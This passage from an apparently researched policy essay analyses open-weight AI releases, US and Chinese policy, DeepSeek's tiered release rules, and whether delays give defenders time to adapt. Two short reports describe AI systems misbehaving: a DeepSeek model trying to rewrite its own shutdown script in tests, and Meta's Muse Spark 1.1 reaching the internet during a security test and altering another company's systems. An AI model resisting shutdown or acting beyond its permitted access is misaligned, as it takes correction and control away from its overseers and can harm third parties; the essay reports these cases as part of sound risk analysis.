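Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that publishing models attracts investors and staff, and that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models. A company that can't serve more customers loses little by letting them run the model themselves. American chip controls therefore slow Chinese developers but give them a reason to publish their models.

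Each restriction on a leading American model can have a similar effect, raising b for a Chinese rival, because a free model stands out more when its best competitors are closed, expensive or likely to refuse. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.

None of these benefits depends on what the Americans promise to do, so the companies' position looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than a coordination problem. But the benefits may not last. Li said "right now", and a company with an established brand and enough chips could earn more by selling access. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) say it is uncertain whether Chinese companies' strategies for making money from open weights are viable in the long term. They also warn that the Chinese government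 may not continue its support, which has played a substantial role.

The expected harm is also growing as models improve. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, who thinks China may come to see models with abilities like those of Mythos as too dangerous to release, especially openly. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could persuade Beijing to act. He is more doubtful about the common prediction that the Communist Party will fear dissidents using open models, because reaching a large online audience in China requires passing several identity checks, and running the best models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars.

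Webster infers that Chinese officials did not see an unacceptable risk in publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, because the Chinese government could have stopped those releases. But he describes the government's general position as undecided, so officials may not have made up their minds about these models either. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 eleven days after his article appeared.

Some developers have held back without any assurance from rivals. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, and that OpenAI paused some internal training for safety reasons. Developers will evidently give up something for safety, but a delay of weeks or months is a much smaller sacrifice than never releasing a model.

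### Rules that depend on what rivals have released

Several developers' safety rules take their rivals' behaviour into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the competitor has done so, judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the reduction. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

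Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

DeepSeek applied the same reasoning to open weights in a 12-page policy summary published on 3 December 2026. 程 (2026) describes in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* how the company will assess each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, then puts it in one of three tiers.

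| Tier | The model's level in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A comparison with DeepSeek's "red lines", strict safeguards and approval by its ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
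| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines |

DeepSeek's policy has some good features. It requires separate approval for a model's online service and its weights, and it favors safeguards that still work after release. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek must also test every candidate for open release without the filters it runs on its own servers, since people who download the model won't have them.

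Those filters can make a large difference. About a week earlier, the consultancy Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without filters and in 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from its own teams, including management, safety and product, and may invite outside experts. 刘 questions whether a company will keep promises like these when safety conflicts with profit. 程 points out that it is unclear how DeepSeek will quantify the safety margin.

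### Why these rules cannot restore containment

The two comparison points in DeepSeek's policy change over time. ChinaTechNews describes the lower one as the strongest downloadable model available. Suppose that model scores 60 on some scale, the leading closed models score 80, and a model must score 70 to derive R. R is still contained. DeepSeek then builds a model that scores 72, which falls in tier L2. If the committee misses the danger and approves its release, R is no longer contained and the lower comparison point rises to 72. The next developer with a model that scores 71 is then in tier L1 and needs no special approval. A rival with no policy could have the same effect by publishing a model that scores 72 first.

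No step in this sequence can be reversed, because people keep their copies of the strongest open-weight model and so the comparison point never falls. Once that model is above R's threshold, the rule allows more models that can derive R, and C would stay close to zero even under a total ban on new releases.

The comparison point can also rise by accident. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that scores the same as the strongest open model on their tests, which have a standard error of 5 points. On average, the best of the ten will actually be about 8 points stronger than that earlier model. When others discover this, they can release models at the new level.

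Conditional rules often help people cooperate in repeated games, because a player who retaliates can go back to cooperating when the other side does. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. As in the earlier example of 20 models, even a small chance that each developer abandons the restrictions makes it likely that at least one will. The other developers' clauses would then allow them to do the same.

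### The case for marginal-risk rules

The best defence of these rules comes from the weakest-link formula. In the earlier example, nineteen models have a restriction score of 0.99 and one has a score of 0.10. If the nineteen developers also relaxed their restrictions to 0.10, C would still be 0.10, and their users would have more freedom without R becoming any easier to get. On this view, a developer that keeps its restrictions after containment has failed gives up revenue and research benefits for nothing.

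But this holds only if everyone looking for R can find and use the worst model. Under the harmonic mean, relaxing the other nineteen would reduce containment from 0.69 to 0.10. A second open-weight model may be smaller, cheaper to run or easier to use, even if it scores no higher than the first.

Two models with the same score can also have different strengths. If each has an independent 30 percent chance of finding the idea that R requires, somebody with both models has a 51 percent chance, and somebody with five such models has an 83 percent chance. DeepSeek's policy partly allows for this by requiring staff to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, though much would depend on how they measure it.

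A marginal-risk rule is most useful before containment fails. If every developer kept strictly below the strongest open-weight model, no release could make a new dangerous result available through greater ability alone. The rule would do much of what a fixed limit does, without requiring anyone to know where R's threshold is. DeepSeek's L1 tier works like this, but L2 lets the company go further. Developers have a strong commercial reason to want their models in L2 or above, because the second-best free model gets hardly any attention.

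### Washington and open weights

US policy in 2026 put more pressure on closed models than on open ones. In June, President Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

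On 4 August the White House showed companies its plan for the tests. According to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the plan covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, although the government may later review open-weight models that make a breakthrough. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) also reports that open models are exempt. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

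MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that exempting open-weight models from the review makes no sense. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, so the review would not cover it.

MacCarthy wants the government to ban open-weight models that fail a safety review. He accepts that people could still find copies, but compares that objection to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. A ban could apply to Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which would make a banned model much harder for ordinary users to get.

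The comparison is weaker for a dangerous result, because gun laws can save many lives even if some criminals keep their guns, while one determined person with a copy of the model may be enough to release R. A review before publication would be more useful, because a ban could still keep the weights from getting out. MacCarthy accepts that US law is hard to enforce against developers abroad, and proposes cooperation with China. He would also make safety compliance a condition of access to the American market. This condition could reduce b for Chinese developers, who publish partly to win users overseas.

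The threats Washington did make had a different purpose. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions in July. Uren explains that Bessent also brought up the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, while the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models and promised to respond to any harmful measures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026).

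Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US had not put any of the companies on the list over distillation. Even if it had, the sanctions would have discouraged distillation but given developers little reason to keep a dangerous model closed.

The new chip rules may have a larger effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. With a twelve-month gap, the company's newest model would be six months old on average, instead of three.

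### Beijing and open weights

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with those who took this as a decision to keep publishing model weights whatever the risk, because Xi's next point was about security and control, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against losing control of AI. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates back to a 2017 Chinese government plan, before today's language models existed.

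Chinese officials had already been discussing limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the commerce ministry's meetings with the companies said the talks covered both closed and more open models. Any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would come into force. Z.ai and Moonshot have since published the weights of stronger models, so any decision Beijing may have made did not stop those releases.

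Chinese legal experts outlined a possible system in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to register them, and more advanced technology would go through a security review. The state would bar the most sensitive models from public release or limit them to domestic use.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

The US and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that, at a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Such a channel could help if a model escaped or an attack looked like the other government's work, but it doesn't commit either side to restrict anything.

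The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", but the clearest commitment was about military use. Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

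Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. None of the commitments described in these reports would limit the publication of model weights.

If the Chinese government did stop its companies from publishing open-weight models, the best open-weight model would come from an American company. The US government exempts American open-weight models from its review, so the US could then become the weakest link.

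### Keeping a capability from the public but not from states

Instead of publishing a model or giving up the ability, governments can keep the model for themselves and stop others from having it. In *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, Hsiao (2026) writes that China and the United States increasingly treat their best models as strategic assets. The Straits Times reports that Chinese officials fear Washington will use Mythos against China, and that the founder of the Chinese security company 360 wants the country to build its own version. Bessent calls America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

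This third choice makes it easier to keep a capability from the public. A government that restricts release avoids arming criminals at home and loses none of its own power, so it may restrict release even if the other side promises nothing. Both countries could close their best models out of self-interest, without a treaty. Companies would still object to the lost business, but governments can overrule them.

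Persuading states to give up the capability themselves is much harder. If R is a weapon, each government may want it whether or not the other has it, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Each would also find it hard to check that the other had given it up. If neither did, closed national models would keep R from ordinary criminals but not from the two governments best able to use it.

Whether that counts as containment depends on who would misuse R. For a cheap way of robbing banks, keeping R from the public may be enough. For a weapon that only a state could build, restricting public access would achieve very little. Each government that holds R can also leak it. If ten governments held R, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak within ten years would be 63 percent.

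The "domestic use" restriction that the Chinese legal experts proposed is even weaker. A model available to companies all over China has many users who could pass on its answers or, if they have the weights, the model itself.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep software from foreigners. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption programs as munitions, and companies could generally sell encryption software abroad only if its keys were limited to 40 bits. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a version with strong encryption in the United States and a weaker version elsewhere.

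Determined users got strong encryption despite the export rules. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. The rules allowed people to export printed books, so supporters published PGP's code on paper, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later version and rebuilt the program.

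Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption software. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Faster computers also made the keys allowed for export less secure every year. In 1995, a researcher in France broke a Netscape message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about eight days. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. American companies complained that they were losing sales for nothing, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the export limits.

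Much of this resembles the situation with open-weight models. One country restricted its own companies, but foreign developers supplied the same thing and people could copy it for free. Still, the controls meant that for most of the decade, ordinary people abroad used weak encryption because it came with their browser. That suited an intelligence agency that wanted to read a lot of messages, but it would not be enough to contain R, because containment has to stop the people who want R badly enough to look for it.

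The precedent fits AI badly in other ways. A few good programmers could write an encryption program from published mathematics, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of chips. PGP's code fitted in a book, but GLM-5.2 would fill about 500 million pages if printed at 3,000 characters a page, with one character for each byte. A government therefore has a better chance of stopping an AI model before its release than it had with PGP, but its chance after release is not much better.

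The main difference is that encryption mostly protects the people who use it, while a dangerous result might spread in the same way and do great harm. Online shopping and banking now depend on encryption. The export controls also did lasting damage, since in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use the old export keys. The public was, on the whole, better off because the controls failed, but that is no reason to expect that it would be better off without containment.

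### The vulnerable world hypothesis

If voluntary restraint and ordinary export controls are not enough, a society would have to decide how much further it was willing to go. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

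Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb requires uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make such a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if nearly everybody had been peaceful, a few people would have used one.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent their citizens from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or as a drop in world economic output of more than half for over a decade. Few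 dangerous results would be that harmful, so his remedies are far too drastic for most of them.

Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safer. Humanity could restrict technological development, or change people's motives so that nobody wanted to cause mass destruction. He thinks neither is promising as a general solution, although slowing particular dangerous technologies could help. The other two are extremely effective policing, which would stop individuals before they act, and effective global governance, which would stop states.

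The policing would have to be extremely effective. If one adult in ten million would use an easy nuke, that is 600 people among about six billion adults. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all of them, the police would need a 99.98 percent chance of stopping each one.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI systems examine the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 percent of world economic output. He argues that a world with easy nukes might have no better option, though he doesn't recommend building the system now and discusses its dangers at length.

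Critics can accept the hypothesis and still reject the panopticon. A government that can watch everyone can use that power against journalists and opponents, and its people might never be able to remove it from power. Bostrom himself warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later ruler could switch on. If permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as devastation, a small chance of an easy nuke would not justify a large chance of tyranny.

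Mistakes would also be a serious problem. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each day, officers would have to deal with about 80,000 innocent people. The officers would also need to know what to look for, and describing R to them would spread the secret, just as it would with a filter.

A universal restriction on AI models would be less intrusive at first, because inspectors could watch large data centres instead of people. Once a home computer could derive R, however, every government would have to inspect its citizens' homes, or let another government do so, to keep the restriction universal. A country that refused for good reasons, such as protecting its people's privacy, would weaken containment as much as one that refused because it wanted R.

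## What a partial restriction can still achieve

A restriction that leaves out some capable models will probably fail eventually, but until it does, defenders have time to prepare. This is the main reply to the weakest-link argument.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when the leading models show what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when equally capable models are widely available.

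Toner was replying to a proposal to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards. She agrees that somebody will attempt an attack and that one success could be catastrophic. But she expects a permanent ban to become more invasive and less effective as the dangerous ability gets cheaper. She compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants but would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

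Toner supports limited restrictions. Keeping the newest models closed for months or years lengthens the buffer, the time society has to prepare before an ability becomes widely available. Forecasting an ability before it arrives also lengthens it. In early 2025, OpenAI said its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this to mean that the buffer for this ability had already begun.

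*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) distinguishes measures that limit AI's abilities or who can use them from measures that reduce the harm a given ability does. It calls the second group adaptation, which includes ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. For an attack on a power grid, these might be criminal penalties, better-protected control systems and backup generators. A society adapts by repeatedly identifying a risk, choosing a response and carrying it out. Its capacity to do this is called *resilience*. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring that capacity, which would help governments judge how much time they need to adapt.

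The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks and that drastic attempts to control AI would make things much worse. They argue that nonproliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If everyone's safety depends on a few companies guarding their models, one theft can defeat the policy, and nobody will have prepared for it.

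However, their wider thesis implies that resilience will be harder to achieve. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because organisations are slow to change how they work. Presumably those organisations will also be slow to adopt new defences, while criminals can move faster because they have no procurement rules to follow.

### When a delay averts harm

Suppose a restriction delays access to an ability by a time D for people who would misuse it, and defenders need a time A to build and deploy a defence. If both periods start when the first model gains the ability, the delay averts the harm as long as A ≤ D.

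If the developer says nothing for s months, defenders start late and the condition becomes A + s ≤ D. If a forecast lets them start f months before the ability exists, the condition becomes A ≤ D + f. A defence that takes eleven months can then be ready by the end of a six-month delay if defenders start five months early.

A restriction that ends before repairs are finished still helps if the harm builds up gradually. If repairs take twelve months and the restriction lasts five, attackers have seven months to exploit the flaws instead of twelve. But if one attack in the first week could do all the damage, the shorter window makes little difference.

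Defences also seldom reach everyone by a particular date. If half of the users who still lack a fix install it each month, 97 percent have it after five months. For a program with 100 million users, about 3 million would still be exposed.

D can also shrink without warning. Toner points out that a new technique could suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking. She is also pessimistic about a world where several new threats arrive within a few years, because defenders would have to deal with them all at once.

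### A software flaw, a pathogen and a result with no defence

Software flaws are the most favourable case, because a repaired program stays repaired. A includes the time to find the flaw, confirm it, write a fix and get users to install it. Anthropic reports that software maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. When Anthropic examined 18 security fixes for Firefox, the typical one had been public for 19 days before it appeared in a release. AISI found that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on hacking. On those figures, a browser's users could be safe well within that time, but businesses often take many weeks or months to install a fix.

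Some repairs take far longer. In 2016, NIST began looking for encryption methods that could withstand quantum computers. It published its first standards in 2024 and plans to retire the vulnerable methods by 2035. A few months of delay would not protect anyone if a way to break the old methods suddenly appeared.

Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw. GLM-5.3 could use a published fix to attack Firefox before users received it, though similar attempts on Chrome failed (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). When a published fix reveals the flaw, D can end soon afterwards, even if every stronger model remains restricted.

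Attackers are already using these gaps. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) cites a report by the security firm GreyNoise on an attack against print-management software that came days after two of the software's flaws became public. According to the report, the attacker used a cheap open-weight model and broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools.

Vaccines take longer than most software fixes. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. The first vaccines to pass large trials received authorisation in Western countries about eleven months after the genome was published, and by the end of 2021 roughly half of the world's people had received a full course. AI could speed up the design, but that was already the quickest part. A six-month restriction would have ended before the first authorisation.

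Preparing a vaccine in advance also means telling its makers which pathogen to expect. If the pathogen's design is the dangerous result, many more people would then know it.

General defences avoid this problem. Toner, who stresses that she is not an expert in biosecurity, suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. A government can stockpile masks without telling the supplier which threat it is preparing for. It has to buy them early, though. Many countries could not get enough masks in the spring of 2020, when every country wanted them.

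If a result has no known defence, as in the extreme case of Bostrom's "easy nuke", A is infinite and delay only postpones the harm. Postponement is still worth something, since people go on living in the meantime and somebody may find a defence. If the chance of finding one is 5 percent a year, a ten-year delay gives a 40 percent chance of finding it, but a six-month delay gives less than 3 percent. The weakest-link argument mostly holds for results like these.

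### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing has been the best real test of whether defenders can use a delay. When it began in April 2026, the partners with access to Mythos Preview included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

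Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 10,000 the partners have fixed. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, companies that quietly repair their own products do not appear in Anthropic's public record. That record covers a separate search of open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November, nearly seven months after the project began:

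| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower figure from Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Garrity counted only fixes marked in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 also include flaws for which maintainers released a fix without replying to the report.

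The pace of fixes also differs between the two measures. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger grew by 4,613 entries between early September and early November, while only 15 more entries were marked fixed. By the broader measure, fixes rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period. Even at the faster rate, maintainers would need more than three years to work through the remaining reports if Anthropic sent no more.

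Many of those reports may not need a repair. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe security flaws and that six described minor ones. He had nine left to assess. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

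The ledger also lists 1,654 duplicates. Some may be flaws that Claude found twice, but Garrity warns that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find it. By September he had counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and an attacker could have found those too.

The repairs are slow because people must review the possible flaws and write the fixes. In October, Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Some maintainers had already asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. Businesses that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to fix more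 than 2,100 flaws.

Fasano and colleagues treated the defenders' head start as ending when GLM-5.3 arrived, 143 days after the project began. If they are right, A was shorter than D for Mozilla's 271 flaws but longer for most of the open-source flaws. In fairness to the maintainers, Anthropic added more than half of the ledger's entries after August, when the weights were already public.

A longer restriction would have helped only a little. At the recent rate, three more months would have allowed time for about 300 more repairs, so paying more people to check and fix code would probably have achieved more. VulnCheck knew of only two attacks on the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. Either the fixes arrived in time or attackers had easier flaws to use.

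### Whether the strongest models can protect everyone

Some people hope that the strongest models will always be able to defend against weaker ones. If the best model finds and repairs every flaw that an unrestricted model could exploit, defence becomes a best-shot problem, in which the best contributor decides the outcome. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, as one part of using the buffer.

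It works only if the defenders find nearly every flaw. Suppose an attacker's model could find 1,000 flaws in a program, and the defenders' stronger model has a 99 percent chance of finding each one. The defenders would miss about ten, and the attacker may need only one. Defenders have a better chance with new software because they can check the code before anyone uses it, which makes A zero for the flaws they catch.

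The fixes also have to reach people. A company that runs a program on its own servers can repair it for every customer at once. Microsoft's September 2026 update fixed about 972 flaws, a record that the security writer Schneier discusses, but each fix protects only the computers that install it. One laboratory can invent a vaccine for the whole world, but many people have to make, deliver and administer the doses. If there is no defence against R, even the best model can't protect against somebody who already has R.

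Relying on the strongest model also concentrates power. It requires someone to stay ahead of everyone else, and a model that can find flaws to repair can also be used to exploit them. The company that owns the model, and any government that can give that company orders, would have the best means of both attack and defence.

They would also decide whom to protect first. Saini's *Security and Vendor response* describes companies that pool flaws found by AI, develop the fixes in secret, and send them to paying subscribers or vetted members before the public. Secrecy makes sense because attackers learn from published fixes, but everyone else stays exposed for longer, including volunteers who wrote some of the software.

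Defenders who depend on one company's model can also lose access overnight, as those using Mythos 5 did when the export order arrived in June. Giving more defenders access to several companies' models would reduce this risk, though each new user is another possible source of leaks. In October Anthropic reorganised Glasswing and its programme for verified security professionals into three tiers, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

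### Fewer attackers, and materials they cannot download

A partial restriction can also reduce the number of people able to cause harm, because many people with little skill or money will give up if the only unrestricted model is expensive and hard to operate.

How much this helps depends on whether one attacker is enough to cause the harm. Stopping 90 percent of would-be online fraudsters might prevent most of the losses, since each fraudster can rob only so many people. For R, one success is enough. Suppose a restriction cuts the 1,000 people in the earlier example to 100, each with a half-percent chance of success per year. The chance that at least one succeeds in the first year falls from near certainty to 39 percent. Defenders then have a 61 percent chance of at least a year's delay, but only a 22 percent chance of at least three years.

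These figures probably overstate the restriction's benefit, because they are calculated as if all 1,000 people were equally capable. A restriction mostly deters the least skilled people, who were the least likely to succeed anyway.

Other controls can still work when the knowledge is freely available, because a weapon may also require rare materials, special equipment and practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* explains that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Even so, enforcing them took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and sometimes military confrontation.

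An attacker who has to complete five physical steps fails if a control stops any one of them, whereas restricting nineteen models achieves little if the twentieth will answer. If control i stops the attacker with probability c_i, and the controls work independently, the attacker gets through all five with probability (1 − c_1)(1 − c_2)…(1 − c_5). If each control works only half the time, that is about 3 percent.

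Each control may still have a weakest link. Toner's list of defences includes screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can check who is buying and whether the sequence is dangerous. An attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't check. But a supplier can start screening at any time and check every later order, whereas a developer can't add a filter to weights that people have already downloaded.

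Materials are easiest to control when few people have an honest use for them. That is true of enriched uranium, but not of the glass, metal and batteries in Bostrom's example. A capable model might also find a method that uses no controlled materials, so governments would have to keep revising their lists of what to control. For a purely digital result, such as a way of breaking a cipher, there may be nothing left to control, because an attacker who has it needs only an ordinary computer.
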